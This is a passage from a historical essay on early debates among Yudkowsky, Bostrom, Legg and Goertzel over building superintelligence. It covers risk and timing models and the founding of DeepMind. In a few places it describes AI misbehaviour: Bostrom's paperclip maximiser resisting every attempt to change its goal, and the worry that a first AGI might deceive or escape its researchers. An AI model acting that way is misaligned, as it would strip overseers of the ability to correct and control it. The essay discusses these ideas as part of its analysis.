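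The arithmetic helps explain why he did not slow down. If nanotechnological war is otherwise certain to kill everyone, not building the AI is worth −1, so building one worth −0.2 is better. Someone who gave up only the belief that an AI would automatically be moral could therefore still think it right to hurry.

The documents contradict his memory in two places. He recalls that until 2000 he thought of every step towards superintelligence as a pure good "without a hint of danger". Yet in September 1998 he had consoled the list that "we might not die at all", and in December he had admitted to Bostrom that an amoral superintelligence would be a real problem. He also recalls that in 2001 he still regarded scientific secrecy as the mark of a villain, but he had written in the *Plan*, last revised that April, that the Institute did not intend to work in the open. In both cases his account makes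 a better lesson because he remembers himself as more naive than the documents show.

### Late 2002

By his own account, trying to write a science-fiction story finally changed Yudkowsky's mind. In 2002 he had written a chapter about general intelligence that contrasted blind natural selection with human foresight. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether the AI Yudkowsky had in mind was too much like a human being, and Yudkowsky answered that engineers probably could not build anything much more alien. He then tried to write a story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thought or evolution. Evolution, human intelligence and this fictional effect all narrowed the future to a small range of possibilities, and he called anything that did this an optimisation process.

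An AI of this sort needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a function that scores the outcomes. If its designers replace only the scoring function, the AI will pursue different outcomes just as capably. A better model makes it better at getting high scores, but gives it no reason to doubt the scores. Yudkowsky no longer needed Bostrom's wicked geniuses to see that intelligence could exist without morality, because he could see that the model and the scoring function were separate parts of the AI.

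He then looked back at his 1997 design and decided that, as far as it was coherent at all, it would have exterminated humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably the machine would have kept collecting the means to pursue the true purpose of life without ever finding such a purpose.

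In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that he knew at once he had to stop and say "I don't know how to do this yet". This admission was embarrassing in a field where people expected either code or a promise to write code once funding arrived. He also gave up an excuse he had often used, that a project which paused to work on safety would lose to one that did not. He had been comparing himself with his rivals, but even the best project in the world could kill everyone if it was not good enough. From then on, his rule was not to go further until he knew it was safe.

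The rule does not rebut the calculation that even a reckless gamble beats certain extinction. Yudkowsky replied that he had been in no position to do the calculation, because someone who does not understand how a machine works cannot estimate the penalty for getting it wrong. That is a good reason to distrust a number like −0.2, but it applies equally to the −1 for nanotechnological war, and he does not explain in these essays what became of that belief. The 2022 critique says it is unclear when he dropped it. Its author mainly argues that people should not defer too much to Yudkowsky on AI risk, because his forecasting record is mixed and he tends to be overconfident. The author adds that Yudkowsky has publicly examined why he took so long to worry about AI, but not why he made such confident and dramatic forecasts. The author admits that the examples are cherry-picked.

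Little evidence from 2002 confirms the date. One commenter on the essay quoted a message of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky said he would be glad to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and settle the legal problems with the drug regulator. He said he was working on AI because nobody would do this and computers kept getting faster. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote the message before or after his change of heart. The email of December 2004 is better evidence. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he missed the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", and that he would now use only algorithms he understood. He added that being the best effort counted for nothing unless it was also adequate. He therefore held the main lessons of the 2008 essays almost four years before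 he wrote them.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky no longer said he was ready to start coding, but he had not given up on building a superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes what he would do with one if he and his colleagues could find the money and people, solve the technical problems and "set a superintelligence in motion" before anyone else threw together a careless one. He had once been racing against nanotechnology, but was now racing against other AI projects.

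Yudkowsky explained coherent extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. Giving him box A would not help him, so a helpful AI would work out what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's proposal applies the same reasoning to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the predicted wishes were too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

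Yudkowsky thought the hardest part was giving a self-modifying machine any stable goal that did not kill everyone. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. He remarked that wiping out humanity was much easier, and that one way to do it was to find a few techniques that worked and tack them together. He later said that this was more or less how he had planned to build a superintelligence in the 1990s.

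In both plans, Yudkowsky left it to the machine to work out what is moral. In 1998 he expected it to discover a morality independent of human beings, but in 2004 he wanted it to derive morality from what they care about, which would at least give it a reason to consider them. A small team would still have launched the machine on behalf of everyone else.

### What he still believed about technology

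Yudkowsky's 2008 essays remain favorable to technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls his father saying that if the present system had existed a century ago, the authorities would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky still thought this outlook was broadly right about who had obstructed progress and why. His main example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. In a discussion Robin Hanson had started about slow drug approval, a commenter noted that the sedative thalidomide left about 10,000 children malformed worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where little of it was distributed. Yudkowsky asked how many people had died waiting for the drugs that did not go wrong. According to a source he cited, the FDA's longer approval process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000, not counting the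 harm from drugs that companies never developed because approval was too slow and expensive.

The range is wide, so the estimate is rough, but even at the low end the delay does four times as much harm as good. One can accept this and still want to delay a superintelligence. At the high end, the delay causes 115,000 more casualties a year than it prevents. Even if all of them died, the delay would take more than 50,000 years to kill as many people as an AI that wiped out the six billion then alive. Regulators can also withdraw a bad drug after approving it, which they could not do with an AI that had killed everyone.

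His hopes for the future had survived too. When he thought about life's misfortunes, he now thought first of death and old age, and he wanted human intelligence to keep increasing over a lifetime. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that technophiles are "more or less correct" about the damage done by regulation, though he had become more sympathetic to what technophobes say about the damage done by technophiles. Although he would later ask governments to halt the development of AI, in 2008 he still doubted that a government could do anything sensible about it. He had also lost much of his old faith in scientists and private companies.

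## Bostrom's case for delay by someone who wants the technology

Bostrom had wanted superintelligence and feared it at the same time, so he did not need to change his mind as Yudkowsky did. In 1998, the year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, he was already disputing Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence would be good. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave this mixture of hope and fear the vocabulary that the AI safety movement still uses. The paper came out of the same circles as the Singularity Institute. Bostrom presented an early version at a Foresight Institute meeting in Palo Alto in April 2001 and thanked Hanson and Atkins, the Singularity Institute's funder, for their comments.

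### Extinction and stagnation

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure. A genocide is local but "terminal", his word for a harm that kills its victims or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, with a bad outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He counted a risk as existential if people could not rule out such an outcome with what they knew at the time. He therefore included the first atomic explosion, because some people had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

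Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arrives but achieves only a very small part of what would have been desirable, perhaps because one uploaded mind makes itself superhuman and stops anyone else from uploading. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value, for instance because competition favours minds that put no effort into play.

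Superintelligence appears in two of the four categories. A badly programmed superintelligence might kill everybody, which would be a bang. Bostrom told a version of Yudkowsky's story in which the Solar System is turned into computers. A flawed superintelligence might also take over and impose its faulty goals, which would be a shriek. Bostrom roughly ranked the bangs by probability and put AI fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and somebody switching off a computer simulation that we might be living in. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

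The crunch is the category that most clearly comes from transhumanism. If a religious or ecological movement took over the world, used surveillance to make its rule unshakeable, and stopped technological progress for good, Bostrom would call this an existential disaster even if people lived safely and even happily under it for a million years. He wrote that without technology the chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil", but this follows from his definition, which already counts a failure to develop as an existential disaster. A reader who doesn't want to become posthuman can fully share his worry about bangs without worrying about crunches. Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang.

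A ban on AI might be a crunch if nobody could ever lift it, but not if it ended after thirty years, because a crunch has to be permanent. Bostrom also raised a harder case. Many people now alive would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future has to include most of them, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. He said that whether it has to include them is a deep problem about value, and left it unresolved. He returned to it the following year, and again in 2026.

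### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom doubted that bans could stop a technology with large commercial potential. The world had too many independent countries and too little surveillance, and with something like self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be fatal. But people could influence how fast different technologies arrived, and sometimes in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, researchers should work on vaccines and antiviral drugs while governments delay biological weapons as long as they can.

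Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He argued that it could advise people on policy and would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanobots and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself "at some point no matter what".

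This is a calmer version of Yudkowsky's argument for speed, and it also leaves out the possibility that extra years of preparation might reduce the danger. Bostrom's principle does not settle whether AI should be sped up or slowed down. Someone who thinks that nanobots are a distant prospect, and that a few decades of research would make superintelligence much safer, can apply the principle exactly as he stated it and conclude that AI should be slowed down.

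Bostrom differed from Yudkowsky much more sharply over force. Yudkowsky had ruled out coercing the developers of dangerous technologies unless they attacked first. Bostrom imagined a laboratory that had just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, with designs for destructive nanobots already on the internet and other laboratories close behind. He wanted governments to restrict the assembler temporarily and monitor its use, put pressure on countries that refused to join, and use force against them if persuasion failed. He argued that merely deciding to go ahead without adequate regulation would then be an act of aggression, since it would endanger everyone else more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He wrote this as a transhumanist who wanted nanotechnology and expected it to do a great deal for medicine.

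### Ten trillion lives a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for haste. Stars are shining on empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom took an estimate that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, which gives 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Each century of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹ lives a second.

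Bostrom also gave a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. If each star supported ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He pointed out that speeding up technology by one second would then seem to do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom rejected this conclusion, because a civilisation that dies out would never settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

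The figure of ten million years follows if a settled universe would last a billion years and each year is worth the same. If the chance of getting there is p and the delay is d years, the expected value is p × (1,000,000,000 − d). Raising p from 99 to 100 per cent is then worth a delay of exactly ten million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is worth nearly twenty million. The comparison is the same whether each second is worth 10²⁹ lives or 10¹³, because a larger population makes delay and extinction worse in the same proportion. The conclusion depends on how long the future is and on giving every year equal weight.

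Bostrom's argument is very sensitive to how much one discounts the future. He wrote, correctly, that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting. But if each year counts for one per cent less than the year before, raising the chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a delay of only about two years. Philosophers who defend total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who will ever live, mostly reject such discounting because they see no reason why happiness should matter less if it comes later. Bostrom also assumed that the future lives would be worth living, and that failing to create a happy person is a loss on the same scale as losing one.

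Later writers have largely forgotten the case for haste. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), notes that they usually use the phrase to mean the value extinction would destroy, although Bostrom coined it to mean the value lost through delay.

### If only people now alive count

Bostrom then considered a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway and none to creating more people. On this view, the loss from extinction would be an average of about forty years of life for each of the six billion people then alive. He placed that loss in the same general range as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

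Transhumanist ideas complicated the argument, because some people now alive might survive long enough to share in the settled universe if medicine learned to reverse ageing or a Singularity came soon. Bostrom thought nobody could confidently put the chance of this below one per cent, and the survivors might live for billions of years with greatly expanded powers. Somebody who cares only about existing people therefore has a strong reason to want technology quickly, before those people die. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against deaths in a catastrophe.

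An example shows how far apart the two views can be. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day, which comes to 620 million in ten years. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, that ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 15 per cent, and that a successful launch would end death from ageing and disease. Suppose also that success leads to a million years with ten billion people alive at any time, each living for a century. That is 100 trillion lives, a tiny number compared with the estimates in *Astronomical Waste*.

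| | Launch now (20% risk) | Wait ten years (15% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths while waiting | 0 | 0.62 billion |
| Expected deaths from a failed launch | 1.64 billion | 1.14 billion |
| Expected deaths among people now alive | 1.64 billion | 1.76 billion |
| Expected future lives | 80 trillion | 85 trillion |

If only people now alive count, waiting loses about 120 million more lives than it saves, and it would have to bring the risk below about 13.5 per cent to be justified. If future people also count, the same facts favour waiting, which gains five trillion lives and loses only about one billion through the ten-year delay in settlement. Critics object that counting future people in this way puts the living at risk. Here it favours the cautious choice, although some people would die whom an early launch might have saved.

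The example also assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried an extinction risk above roughly 0.6 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would cancel the five-point gain, and even a total utilitarian should launch now. Binder (2021) examines this trade-off in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and reports surprise at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might sometimes make a catastrophe more likely by encouraging them to launch.

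### *Superintelligence* and *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom continued to hope for what the transhumanists had wanted. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected a superintelligence to develop any technology that people could foresee, including ways to end ageing, upload minds and revive people frozen after death. The paper also describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom still wanted designers to give a superintelligence the right values.

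From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he developed these ideas into *Superintelligence* (2014), a New York Times bestseller. The book did more than anything else he wrote to spread the fear of a misdesigned machine, but it ends with what humanity stands to gain. In the last sentence he says that the principal moral priority, at least from an "impersonal and secular" perspective, is to reduce existential risk and reach a future that makes a "compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment". "Impersonal" here means that possible future people count as well as existing ones, as they do for the total utilitarian in *Astronomical Waste*.

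The Institute closed in April 2024, according to Bostrom's page *Media resources and contact information*. That year he published *Deep Utopia*, about what would be left for people to do if everything went right. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, summarizes its subject as what will happen if AI fixes everything. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said that most people can name several dystopias but would struggle to name one utopia, and that few imagined utopias are places anyone would want to live. He would hardly have written a book on this problem if he had decided that superintelligence was simply a threat.

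### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

By 2026 Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, in a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die anyway. He thought building superintelligence was more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette. He set future generations aside and worked out what would be best for existing people, the branch of the argument he had left as a balancing act in 2003.

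Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, giving a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would drop to 33 per cent.

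Bostrom assumed the 1,400-year figure in his model and did not derive it from anything known about medicine or AI. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) based its headline about what superintelligence could do on that figure, although it called the estimate theoretical.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom added time. In the fuller model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. If the initial risk is p and the yearly rate of improvement is r, the expected years of life from launching after t years are

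40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) × 1,400.

The first part is the life people get while waiting. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, it falls to 18 per cent in the first year, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die that year, and each of them would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an immediate launch, which is a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only eight months.

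| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In this model, long delays make sense only if the danger is great and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and waiting gains nothing if research makes no progress. But at 99 per cent risk with no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger is close to that level, so they could accept the model and still want their ban.

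Bostrom tested other assumptions and concluded that they change the answers but not the general pattern. The changes are large for pessimists, however. If people value each year of life three per cent less than the one before, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between now and never falls from 97 per cent to about 44, and the best delay at 50 per cent risk and one per cent safety progress a year rises from zero to 29 years. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on people caring as much about a year of life a thousand years away as about next year. Bostrom also assumed in some versions that life after superintelligence is better than life now, which moves the best launch date earlier again.

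### When to pause, and who could

His practical advice comes from another model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom assumed that the risk would then fall at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year, after which progress would slow. On those numbers, the best plan is often what he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then waiting between a few months and a few years before deploying it fully.

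Much of the argument depends on the rapid early progress, which is a guess. If the first AGI can deceive the people who study it, or escape from them, the months after its creation may be the most dangerous. Bostrom also had trouble finding anyone who could carry out the pause. He preferred that the leading company use up its lead on extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he judged the current lead to be only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model. A longer pause would need rivals to agree or governments to step in, and he worried about both kinds.

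Bostrom listed more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive work into secret military programmes, or let computing power pile up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. Enforcing it might require a powerful apparatus of control. It might also become permanent, so that nobody ever gets the benefits. This is the crunch he described in 2002, in which a world government makes itself secure and stops progress for good. A ban could include an end date or a clear safety test to guard against this. Bostrom thought that letting developers go ahead once they met a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubted that anyone could define the standard precisely enough.

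Haste is worth so much in the paper's models because people are dying, so waiting would do much less harm if a treatment for ageing were developed without superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that if everyone became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI by fifty years. This result fits well with the old transhumanist programme, since it gives someone who wants a very long life and fears AI good reason to fund research on ageing and delay AGI.

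### Replies to the timing argument

Many readers took the paper as a call to speed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), under the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he mentioned that slowing down might make sense near the very end. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also read it as mostly favouring haste. In *Full speed ahead*, he called such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, while saying that there were things to admire about Bostrom. Bostrom had written that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. He called its central claim, that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, "clear" in the copy on his website but only "plausible" in the copy he posted to an online forum.

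Commenting on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model counts years and quality of life but leaves out most of what people want, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival and, for some, a world they understand. He also argued that nobody asks the patient in the surgery comparison, because a planner calculates when to operate and decides. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without saying who should make it. He had considered people's concern for their children in the paper, but thought that their love for their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, might roughly balance it.

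Kulveit's objection is strongest against the comparison with a single patient. A patient who accepts a 20 per cent risk of dying in surgery risks only one life, and the family and the hospital survive either way. An early launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100, and gave the other three 1,400 years each, would then come out level with never launching. Few people would consider that fair, even if average life expectancy stayed the same.

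Another commenter attacked the person-affecting view, arguing that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on the slightest hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The commenter compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill anybody in the way of a personal goal. A defender replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and pointed to falling birth rates and to surveys in which people do not find human extinction uniquely bad. Both can be right, since someone may care less about future people than about present ones and still think it would be terrible if there were none.

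Bostrom conceded that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He regarded it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thought it worth examining separately, as he had done with the impersonal part in 2002 and 2003. He had also planned to analyse the best timing from the impersonal side, but he put that analysis off because the paper was already too long, and warned that he might never write it.

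## The position that careful people should build it first

In Bostrom's models, careful people can choose when to launch. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had taken part in Yudkowsky's online discussions for years, thought that if they waited, somebody else would make that choice. He said so in 2008, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's account of giving up his original plan. The surviving copy of the thread omits the commenters' names, but the people replying to him call him Shane Legg. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, the oldest of today's large companies created to build AGI.

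### Legg's objection

Legg described Yudkowsky's strategy as first finding an extremely robust solution to the problem of Friendly AI, and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought that someone who studied safety without a concrete design in mind would probably miss important things. He also thought that finding such a solution would take longer than other people needed to build a powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on finding it before building was unlikely to build one first.

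Legg did not dispute the danger, and he wanted someone who took it seriously to build AGI first. Most AI researchers he talked to about safety thought the idea was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was probably the one that would matter.

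Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an AGI built by people who ignore safety. A team that solves safety first would build one with a 90 per cent chance of survival, but has only a 5 per cent chance of beating the others. The overall chance of survival is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14 per cent. A team that hurries, and does what it can about safety, might have a 50 per cent chance of being first with a machine that offers a 40 per cent chance of survival. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25 per cent, and Legg is right. But if the hurried machine is no safer than one built without regard for safety, the total falls to 10 per cent. On these numbers, hurrying makes sense only if the hurried machine offers more than an 18 per cent chance of survival.

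The replies mostly attacked the idea that partial safety work provides much safety. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that a team cannot add Friendliness to a finished design at the last minute. He compared this to knowing 100 bits of a 150-bit key, where finding another ten is useless because the lock still does not open. He accepted that if doom was otherwise 99.9 per cent certain, people should use a plan known to have a one per cent chance of working, but he rejected the hope that a plan might work when nobody could say why it should.

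Yudkowsky agreed with Nesov and told Legg to stop thinking about his rivals, since the problem would not get easier because somebody else was close. He also thought there was "an upper bound on how smart you can be" while still charging ahead, so any rival able enough to build an AGI would probably notice the danger first and stop, as he had. He admitted that he was generalising from his own case.

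One commenter found this much too comforting. Intelligent people can have different values, and some, like oil executives, may accept more risk to strangers than others would. Decent people may also work for institutions that push them to act against their values. This commenter's forecast proved better, since some founders of the leading AI companies, like Legg, knew Yudkowsky's arguments well and went ahead anyway. Another commenter granted that beating a more reckless rival can justify taking fewer precautions, but warned that people apply this reasoning in a biased way, because someone who wants to build an AGI has a motive to think that everyone else is reckless.

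### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had also joined the 2008 thread, doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, had jointly paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and for a time he held the title of the Institute's director of research. By 2010 the Institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. When he wrote about the project online, the Institute's sympathisers filled the comments with hopes that he would fail. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

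His answer, an essay of October 2010 that IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reprinted, attacks what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". This is the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. He objected to "highly likely", and complained that he had never found the argument for it written out, so he assembled one himself from four premises:

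- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it will quite probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

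He found the first premise reasonably plausible and the others much less so. Human values had changed over the centuries and survived, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after some system had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds that the last premise was true and expected researchers to learn them from experiments with early systems.

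This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that AGI will probably kill everybody. It is a weaker defence of building AGI, because Goertzel could not estimate the chance of a hard takeoff either, so he could not say that the odds were good.

Goertzel's case against demanding proof has held up better. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to run. Nesov had already given a partial answer in 2008, when he wrote that the point of provability was to know what one was doing at all. But that standard is also hard to meet for a kind of machine that doesn't yet exist.

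Goertzel therefore wanted people to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' assistants, and to study their ethics along with their intelligence. Once a theory had emerged, humanity would decide together whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. The plan resembles Bostrom's later advice to reach AGI and then wait. Goertzel did not explain how humanity would decide, or what would stop a company from ignoring the decision. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever anyone did, which makes the option to pause seem unrealistic.

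Goertzel wanted AGI soon because he thought it would cure diseases and lengthen life, so people who held it back out of speculative fear were, he joked, "killing my grandma". The argument was an old one in these circles, and Yudkowsky had made it about his own grandparents ten years before. Goertzel also hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing", with everyone else free to follow or to stay as they were. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) opens with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, listing the views he shared with Goertzel. Both thought that involuntary death is bad, that technology can prevent it, and that people can improve themselves by merging with machines. They disagreed about what had to happen before anyone built AGI.

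### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute helped the people building AGI more through its conferences than through its research. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman, dates Peter Thiel's funding of the Institute to 2005, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. The following year Thiel, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. It ran every year until 2012 and drew futurists, transhumanists, Extropians, AI researchers and science-fiction writers. The first programme included Bostrom, Max More and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who opposed human enhancement.

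*The Singularity Wars*, a history of the organisations with "Singularity" in their names, describes the Summit as the Institute's main publicity tool and as "always off-topic". Famous speakers gave the Institute some respectability, but they talked about whatever technology interested them. Goertzel praised the organisers for inviting people who disagreed with them, while a donor who commented on the history thought it bizarre to give such people stage time. The Institute changed its name in 2013 because it had sold the Summit and the word "Singularity" to Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil had led.

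By then the Summit had brought together people who wanted to build AGI and people with money. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012, and Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in 2012.

### DeepMind's first money

Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, traces DeepMind to a talk that Legg gave in 2009. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), that Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned, smiling, that it would do things people could not control. When someone in the audience asked for the remedy, Legg repeated the question, "How do we stop it?", and giggled. Mallaby thinks he laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate without laughing. Legg was still worried in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, when he called AGI his "number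 1 risk for this century".

Accounts of how DeepMind got its first money differ in detail. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that Hassabis approached him at a party at his San Francisco house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing and knew that Thiel loved chess. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* (2026), Mallaby says the two first spoke at the Summit and that the real pitch came the next day at Thiel's house. Hassabis opened by remarking on the balance between the bishop and the knight. The Times reports that Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million, while Mallaby says it paid $2 million for half the company.

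However the evening went, Thiel's money mattered. Few people were interested in AI in 2010, and Mallaby says Hassabis had no alternative, because nobody else was "crazy enough" to back a company whose first product was more than a decade away. The introduction may not have mattered as much, since Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and might well have found another way to do so.

Tallinn's part in funding DeepMind is easy to exaggerate. He replied to a discussion-site post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had not taken part in the first round. His fund had joined the second and third and ended up with about one per cent of the company.

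The founders made the same argument Legg had made in 2008. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, saw no contradiction in this. He said the goal was to make the technologies less harmful, "not to eliminate them or pause their development".

### OpenAI and Anthropic

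OpenAI was founded in response to DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligence could follow Musk's colonists to Mars. Musk lost his influence over the company when Google bought it in 2014. In July 2015, at Musk's birthday party, the Google co-founder Larry Page told him that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans.

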